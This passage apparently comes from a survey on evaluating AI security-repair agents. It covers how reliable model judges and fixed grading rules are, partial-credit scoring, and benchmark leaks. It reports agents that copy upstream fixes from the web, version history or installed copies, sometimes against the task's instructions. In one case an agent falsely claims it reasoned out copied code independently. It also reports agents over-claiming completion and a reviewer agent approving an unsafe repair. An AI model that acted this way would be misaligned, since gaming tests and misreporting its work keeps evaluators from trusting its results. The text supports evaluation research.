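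The most serious failure occurs when the judge's errors differ between the arms being compared. In the earlier example, the judge who favoured planning accepted every good patch and reported 55% and 46% for two arms with the same true rate of 40%. A researcher who corrects both with the average false acceptance rate of 17.5% gets 45.5% and 34.5%. This widens the false gap from nine points to about 11, because the correction divides by 0.825, which enlarges every difference, real or not. To avoid this, the researcher needs a validation sample from each arm.

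### Three graders for the same exploits

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a grader's errors can vary between agents. The benchmark scores exploits rather than repairs. An agent writes a proof of concept (PoC) for one of 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel or in the JavaScript engines of Chrome (V8) and Firefox (SpiderMonkey). The grader then decides whether the PoC triggers that vulnerability or some other bug.

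The researchers compared two fixed rules with a model judge. One rule accepts any PoC that crashes the vulnerable version, and the stricter rule also requires the fixed version to exit cleanly. The model judge reads the PoC and the output from the vulnerable version, the fixed version and the latest release, then decides whether the evidence points to the right vulnerability. The table shows how many of the 103 V8 tasks each grader counted as solved for two of the agents.

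| Grader | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 49 | 23 |
| Any crash of the vulnerable version | 58 | 42 |
| Crash of the vulnerable version, clean exit of the fixed one | 18 | 17 |
| Model judge | 49 | 23 |

Under the stricter rule, the agents look nearly equal, although Codex solved more than twice as many tasks. The rule accepted 18 of Codex's 49 real successes and none of its failures. For Claude Code, it accepted 17 attempts, made up of 11 of the 23 real successes and six failures. The formula would not correct the comparison for a researcher who had validated the rule only on Codex. The researcher would divide Claude Code's 17 by 18/49 and get about 46, twice the true number.

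Manual review counted 464 successes across the agents and targets. The crash rule accepted all of them, along with 117 false ones. The stricter rule missed 204 successes and accepted 29 false ones. It often rejected a valid PoC because the fixed version still misbehaved for another reason. For example, one PoC for a Linux flaw caused the expected memory error in the vulnerable version and did nothing in the latest one, but it also triggered a related bug that remained in the fixed version. The model judge missed 13 successes and accepted four false ones. Lee and colleagues also tried accepting a clean exit from either the fixed or the latest version, but this rule still produced 61 false successes.

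This is probably the best published result for a model judge in security, but the conditions were favourable. A successful exploit leaves a crash report, unlike a successful repair. For the browser engines, that report names the file and line, and the judge made no errors on them. All 17 of its errors were on Linux, where the evidence was less specific. The reference labels also came from a manual review of the judge's own verdicts, so reviewers who trusted the judge may have missed some of its errors.

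### Model judges on long coding records

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a more ordinary judging task. In each case, the model had to decide whether an agent's work met one requirement from a rubric (a list of scoring criteria). People had labelled all 2,458 cases, of which 843 came from coding agents. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments).

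The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%. The human annotators averaged 90.5% against the final labels, so the best model was close to human accuracy. Newer models may well do better.

The denominator of the correction formula, $a - f$, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is about 0.79 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for the weakest judge, a small Llama model with 61.7% balanced accuracy. Dividing by 0.23 more than quadruples any error in the observed rate.

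The judges commonly made the error of accepting partial evidence. In a condensed example, an assistant had to keep both a secret key and its own instructions hidden from the user. It refused to paste the key but revealed a hidden rule by citing it as the reason. The judge had to decide only whether the assistant had kept the instructions hidden, and it answered yes because the key was safe. A judge that accepts the portal patch because downloads are safe makes the same mistake. The judges also made the opposite error, demanding things the requirement did not mention. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini and Opus were more likely to overlook a missing step.

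A change in procedure can change the error rates, so a team has to validate the judge exactly as it will use it. A stricter prompt raised the coding score of one small Qwen model by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. Asking about four or five requirements in one call lowered every tested model's score on coding records, often by ten points or more. Repeated votes by the same model helped up to about three to five votes, but more votes could not remove errors that the model makes every time. A second model may catch some of those errors, since the errors of the three leading models overlapped by only about 21% on average.

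These results cover only clear requirements, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous ones. Most of the coding requirements are also about an agent's conduct, and it is usually easier to tell from a record whether an agent followed the project's rules than whether every path to the flaw is closed.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Checking only the cases that a judge or program flags reveals its false alarms but not its misses. The automatic screen that Bai and colleagues used flagged 331 patches that had passed the other checks. Manual review confirmed a vulnerability in 95 of them, so 71% of the flags were false alarms. Nobody manually reviewed the other 2,844 patches, which the screen accepted, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how many of those were vulnerable.

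They also report at least one missed chance to detect the error in 59 of the 95 cases. This count needs care because it comes from the model judge, which flags a later step, such as a review, if the record shows no task-specific security reasoning about how well the agent verified its work or how much code it considered. A better review at that step might still have missed the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 also agreed less on these two aspects than on the others. The share also depends on the agents, since 22 cases came from a tool that wrote each patch in a single message and left no later step to flag.

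In 28 of 32 cases from one group of cooperating agents with a dedicated security reviewer, the model judge flagged at least one of the reviewer's steps. One reviewer approved a repair and reported no remaining issues while an unsafe setting was still in the code.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, false alarms could have made a one-page file of coding rules appear to nearly halve the number of bugs. Sandeep Dhuri tested whether the file made agents write safer code. Automatic checkers raised 31 findings: 11 in code written without the file, six with it and 14 with a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri then read all 31 without knowing which setup each came from and rejected every one as a false alarm. Fourteen were harmless comparisons of payment identifiers.

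Dhuri also reviewed over-claims, which the study defines as messages that claim completion when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. A program had flagged 15. Dhuri confirmed 14 in a blind reading and 13 in a later reading, after learning the setups. The message rejected the second time opened by saying that two functions were not implemented, so Dhuri had first confirmed a claim that the agent had not made. A second reader would probably have caught this, but the study had only one, so it reports no kappa, a measure of agreement between readers. The blinding was also imperfect, because 21 of the 687 messages reviewed mentioned the rules file.

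Dhuri, who did the reading alone, also wrote the rules file, the tasks, the hidden tests and the predictions. Eleven of the 13 over-claims came from Codex working under the rules file, which told agents to require an idempotency key, a label that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex added this requirement to routes that the task had not named. The hidden tests never sent a key, so most of them failed, although Codex's own tests passed. Dhuri accepts that Codex's interpretation of the file is defensible. A second rater using the same definition might confirm all 11 over-claims and still think the tests were wrong.

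There are several reasons to trust Dhuri's verdicts. The design was public before the run, the worksheets are public too, and the 31 rejected findings had tended to support the predicted result. Dhuri also checked for missed cases. The first pass covered only messages that the program had flagged, so Dhuri searched again with broader patterns, found 70 more messages, and confirmed 68 of them. The program had found only seven of the 28 runs in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive action.

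### Should a model judge score at all?

Some evaluators accept only checks that a program can run. Dhuri determined the study's outcomes from hidden tests, server logs and code changes, and treated the agents' statements only as claims. *CWE-bench* likewise leaves the scoring to a program and uses its panel of model judges to find faults in that program.

The best case for relying on executable checks is that anyone can rerun one and get the same answer. A confident report or a famous model's name can't influence the check, and it doesn't change when a company updates its judging model. If it is wrong, a reader can find the faulty line and correct it for every patch at once. A model judge may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the patch, and its written reasons may not show why it accepted one patch and rejected another. Such errors are hard to notice and easy to exploit when the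 scores decide which agent a company buys or how a developer trains the next model.

Those who favour model judges can answer that a program checks only what somebody thought to write down. No test covers the portal's view route, but a reader who opens it can see that the check is missing. A fixed rule can also fail when all the evidence is available. The stricter rule in Lee and colleagues' benchmark relied on running the right programs, but it still discarded 204 of 464 valid exploits because an exit code does not show which bug caused a crash. Writing tests also takes human judgement. Dhuri's hidden tests applied one reading of an ambiguous rule to every agent.

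The dispute is easier to settle when a model rejects a patch than when it accepts one, because a working attack proves the flaw is still there, whatever a reader thinks of the patch. If a model objects that the view route has no ownership check, a developer can test this by requesting the contract as Bob, so the objection is useful even if the model is often wrong. But when a model accepts a patch and nobody runs anything, no later step exposes a mistake, and people stop looking for the flaw. A team should not rely on a model alone to accept a security repair. When comparing thousands of patches, it can tolerate some false acceptances if it has measured them separately for each setup.

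### Partial credit

A verdict of resolved or not resolved hides how close a patch came. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, proposes a Security Repair Score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{SRS} = C\,(0.5\,S + 0.5\,F)$$

$C$ is 1 if the patched program compiles and 0 if it doesn't. $S$ is 0 if the exploit still works and up to 1 if the patch blocks it, with deductions for warnings from a static analyser. $F$ is the number of the project's tests that pass, divided by the number that pass with the developers' own fix.

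Al-Maamari applied the score to 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities. An old Gemini Flash model wrote the patches, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but they illustrate the measure well. The patches averaged 0.832 for function and 0.251 for security, or 0.542 overall. An unchanged program would score 0.5, because it would compile, pass its tests and block nothing, so the average patch scored only 0.042 higher than no patch.

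The overall mean also describes few patches. Most scored either close to 0.5 or exactly 1, and only one scored between 0.8 and 1. Those close to 0.5 kept the program working but did not fix the flaw. The function score can also hide damage, since a patch that breaks one test in a thousand still gets 0.999. Just over half of the patches failed both the exploit test and at least one functional test, but the median function score was 0.999.

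The separate scores are more useful to a developer than their average, because a high function score with a low security score shows that the model preserves behaviour but misunderstands the flaw. The share of patches that passed everything, 24.8% in this study, is the figure to compare with other success rates.

Even that share depends on the exploit test. The portal patch blocks the PoC and passes every regression test, so without analyser warnings it would score a perfect 1. If the test also included the view route and gave half the security marks for each route, the patch would score 0.75, although Bob could still read every document on the server.

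## Did the agent repair the flaw or retrieve the answer?

Suppose the document portal is open source, and its maintainers have already released a patch that checks ownership on both routes. The company's agent finds the patch online and copies it. Bob can no longer open Alice's contract, but Alice still can. A judge who has checked the delivered code should call the flaw resolved, wherever the patch came from.

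The source of a fix matters if the company wants to know whether the agent can repair a flaw that nobody has fixed before. Next month someone may report a hole in the portal's search page, with no patch to copy, and the agent's success on the document routes is weak evidence of how it would do there. Because most tests of repair agents use old flaws with public fixes, it is easy to read a single success rate as a measure of whether the agent can repair new flaws, when it only measures whether its patches work on old ones.

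A copied patch needs the same checks as any other. An agent that copied the 2016 fix for plexus-utils would have left the same gap, which the developers closed nine years later.

### Where known answers leak in

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University recorded three leaks in runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first came through the web. A flaw in xz, a Go package for compressed files, let an attacker make a function read input without limit. After reading the bug description, the agent's first four actions were web requests, and the fourth fetched the upstream fix. The agent's patch passed the PoC and the maintainer test.

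In another case, the agent found the answer in the project's full version history, which the researchers had deliberately left in place. The flaw was in bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages, and the bug description mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent searched the history for that issue, found a commit with the change it needed, and followed it almost line by line.

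The third leak was in an early version of the test setup. The researchers told the agent to look up build and test information in a folder that also held the evaluation program's files, including the upstream fix for a PHP flaw. The agent's edits were identical to that fix. Loose permissions of this kind affected about 5% of cases in one full run.

An agent can also find the answer in an installed copy of the repaired software. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, scores agents on the SusVibes tasks by Zhao and colleagues, in which an agent rewrites a feature that a programmer once built insecurely. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task from Mako, a Python library for page templates. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 found a working version of the missing function in a copy of Mako inside the project folder. It wrote that the copy confirmed "the implementation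 I'd reasoned out independently", but the log contains no earlier draft, and the agent had reproduced the code character for character, including a comment that cited an issue number. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar copying from leftover build files and a second source directory.

### Fixes from memory

A model may also have seen the fix in its training data, in which case the log contains no search. In the Endor Labs review, Compagna attributes 137 of 182 confirmed cases to the model's memory and six to copies in the project folder, which leaves 39 for version history and the web.

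The reviewers looked for details too specific to be a coincidence, such as comments hundreds of characters long, typos, and vulnerability identifiers that appeared in the upstream fix but not in the task. In a task from Plone, a content management system, the agent reproduced the developers' comments about which file types a browser may display. This method misses cases where a model recalls the idea of a fix but writes it differently.

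The instructions prohibited agents from recovering an existing fix by any method. An agent can stay off the web, but it is less clear how it could avoid using a fix it remembers.

After the review, the share of tasks that Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved securely fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Copying may not explain the whole drop, because Endor Labs also changed how it scored the security tests. The old method sometimes passed code that failed the relevant test. Compagna attributes most of the changes across the leaderboard to the copied fixes. One setup, Codex with GPT-5.4, gained 4.5 points. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has something to gain from low scores for coding agents.

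Agents can't have produced every successful patch by remembering the upstream fix. Le and colleagues point out that if agents mostly recalled those fixes, their patches should also pass the maintainers' tests, but many fail.

### How PatchBench detects a memorised patch

Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents' patches resemble the developers' own. Their score, DiffBLEU, combines four comparisons, each between 0 and 1:

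$$D = 0.3\,W + 0.3\,K + 0.2\,S + 0.2\,F$$

$W$ measures how many short sequences of code the changed lines share, and $K$ does the same with extra weight on programming keywords. $S$ compares the structure of the surrounding code, and $F$ compares how data moves through it. The program ignores comments and the wording of error messages, and it keeps added lines separate from removed ones. A patch counts as memorised if $D$ exceeds 0.75. For example, values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give a $D$ of 0.76, just above the threshold.

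The team set the threshold using a sample of patches that three security researchers had labelled as similar or dissimilar to the developers' versions. In a second sample of 100 patches, no dissimilar patch scored above the threshold, and only 1.1% of the patches below it were similar.

The table shows the share of patches above the threshold on the older benchmark SEC-bench and on PatchBench.

| Model and agent | Model alone, SEC-bench | With the agent, SEC-bench | With the agent, PatchBench |
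|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

A high similarity score doesn't prove that the model memorized the fix. If a flaw needs only one bounds check, two competent developers may write nearly the same line. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the models' training data.

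Shen and colleagues suggest that agents recall more because they see more of the surrounding code, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Agents can compile and test their patches, so they may work out the developers' solution more often. Le and colleagues found that SEC-bench keeps each project's full version history, so unless Shen and colleagues removed that history, some agents may have read the fix in it.

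### Moving old flaws into new code

To make memorised patches less useful, Shen and colleagues changed the code around all 213 flaws in PatchBench:

1. They reversed the developers' fix to get a change that puts the flaw back.
2. They searched for the newest version of the project in which that change still worked. The program had to compile, the PoC had to cause the same error, and the original fix had to stop it.
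3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into a new function. After this step, the original patch no longer fitted.
4. They wrote a reference repair for the altered code by hand and discarded tasks where the developers' patch had missed the root cause.

As the table shows, the share of memorised patches fell almost to zero. The new code was probably only part of the reason. PatchBench includes only flaws whose proper repair lies away from the crash, so an agent that adds a guard at the crash site will produce a patch unlike the reference. About 40% of the patches scored 0 because they changed entirely different places from the reference patch.

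Agents stopped the PoC about as often on PatchBench as on SEC-bench. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, stopped it 97.3% of the time on SEC-bench and 97.2% on PatchBench. It fully solved only 59.2% of the PatchBench tasks, but that figure reflects stricter checks, so these results don't show how much agents had relied on memory. A direct test would give agents the same flaws in original and altered code and apply the same strict checks to both.

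### Copying does not prove inability

An agent that copies a fix may also be able to write one itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks (68%). The tasks were ordinary software changes, so the share may differ for security repairs.

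Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* gives figures for an earlier version of the same benchmark. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent. According to a model's audit of the records, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted web access, Opus's success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original rate, but the rate fell by only 14. If all the lost successes were on tasks where Opus had retrieved the fix, it could still solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving it.

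The size of the problem also depends on the model. Jain found a drop of less than one point for the older Opus 4.6. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found that improper passes became more common over several generations of models and then much rarer in the newest ones. They didn't give every model the same access to history and the web, so the recent fall may not be due to the models themselves.

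### Remedies and their cost in realism

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still leak | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use recent flaws | Recall from training data | Fixes on the web or in the test environment | Low, but few flaws qualify and they soon become old |
| Alter the code | Word-for-word copying | The idea behind the fix | The agent works on code that no developer would have written |
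| Restrict access | Searches of the web, history and installed copies | Fixes in the model's memory | The agent loses documentation, packages and history that developers use |
| Read the record of each run | Credit for visible copying | Recall that leaves no trace | None for the agent, but reviewers need time and judgement |

An agent tested on recent flaws can still find the fixes through a web search. The FLAWED researchers chose vulnerabilities too new to be in the models' training data, yet they had to exclude 400 patches because the model had searched for the upstream fix. An older result suggests that agents can often repair flaws without having memorized the fixes. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) groups flaws by the year they were detected and reports that a repair agent produced plausible patches for 46% to 63% of them in almost every year, including flaws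 whose fixes were certainly not in its model's training data.

Newer benchmarks can leak too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that set of ordinary coding tasks increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. But Dan et al. and Jain found a lot of copying on SWE-bench Pro.

Switching off an agent's search tool is not enough to restrict its access, because an agent with a shell can still download files. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that six kept the full version history and none blocked network access. They recommend giving the agent a single version of the code without its history, and storing the answers where only the evaluation program can read them. Luo and colleagues describe a benchmark repair that closed off the history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere.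 An agent opened that copy in one of seven new runs. They recommend running agents again after each benchmark repair and reading the new records.

Some access is hard to remove without making the task artificial. Jain let agents download packages from approved registries because many projects won't build without them. But a registry may also offer the fixed version of the software being tested.

Reading the records lets agents keep their normal tools, but reviewers can disagree about what counts as improper. Two researchers who worked with Luo labelled 39 passing runs and agreed on 34. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25.

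Researchers must also decide how to count copied fixes. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks but copies the fix in 20 of them. Its success rate is 60% if the copies count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if those tasks are excluded. Excluding them inflates the score of an agent that searches mainly when it is stuck, because its hardest tasks drop out of the total. Counting them as failures understates the ability of an agent that could have solved many of them alone. The clearest report lists 40 tasks solved without copying, 20 copied and 40 failed. Researchers can then rerun the 20 copied tasks with the answers removed.

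### What a human maintainer would do

Searching the history is good engineering. Le and colleagues say that a developer asked to fix the bluemonday flaw would have done exactly what the agent did. Compagna likewise concedes that using remembered knowledge isn't necessarily wrong in ordinary work, since human developers do it too. If a reliable patch exists, a company should want its agent to find it instead of inventing another. Testing an agent without history or web access may therefore underestimate how well it would perform at work.

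The objection is strongest for information that would already exist when a new flaw appears. The commit that helped with bluemonday seems to have been an earlier repair of a similar problem, so a maintainer facing the new flaw would have had it too. Removing that commit would hide an agent's ability to recognise that an old solution fits a new case, which is a useful skill. The objection is weaker for the upstream fix for the new flaw, because no maintainer could have looked it up before somebody wrote it.

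A test of how well an agent handles new flaws could keep the project's history up to the day the flaw was reported and remove everything later, including newer installed copies of the project. This takes more work than deleting the whole history. A company that only wants to clear a backlog of known vulnerabilities can let the agent use the web and the full history, and count a copied fix as a success if the fix blocks every path to the flaw in the company's own version of the code.
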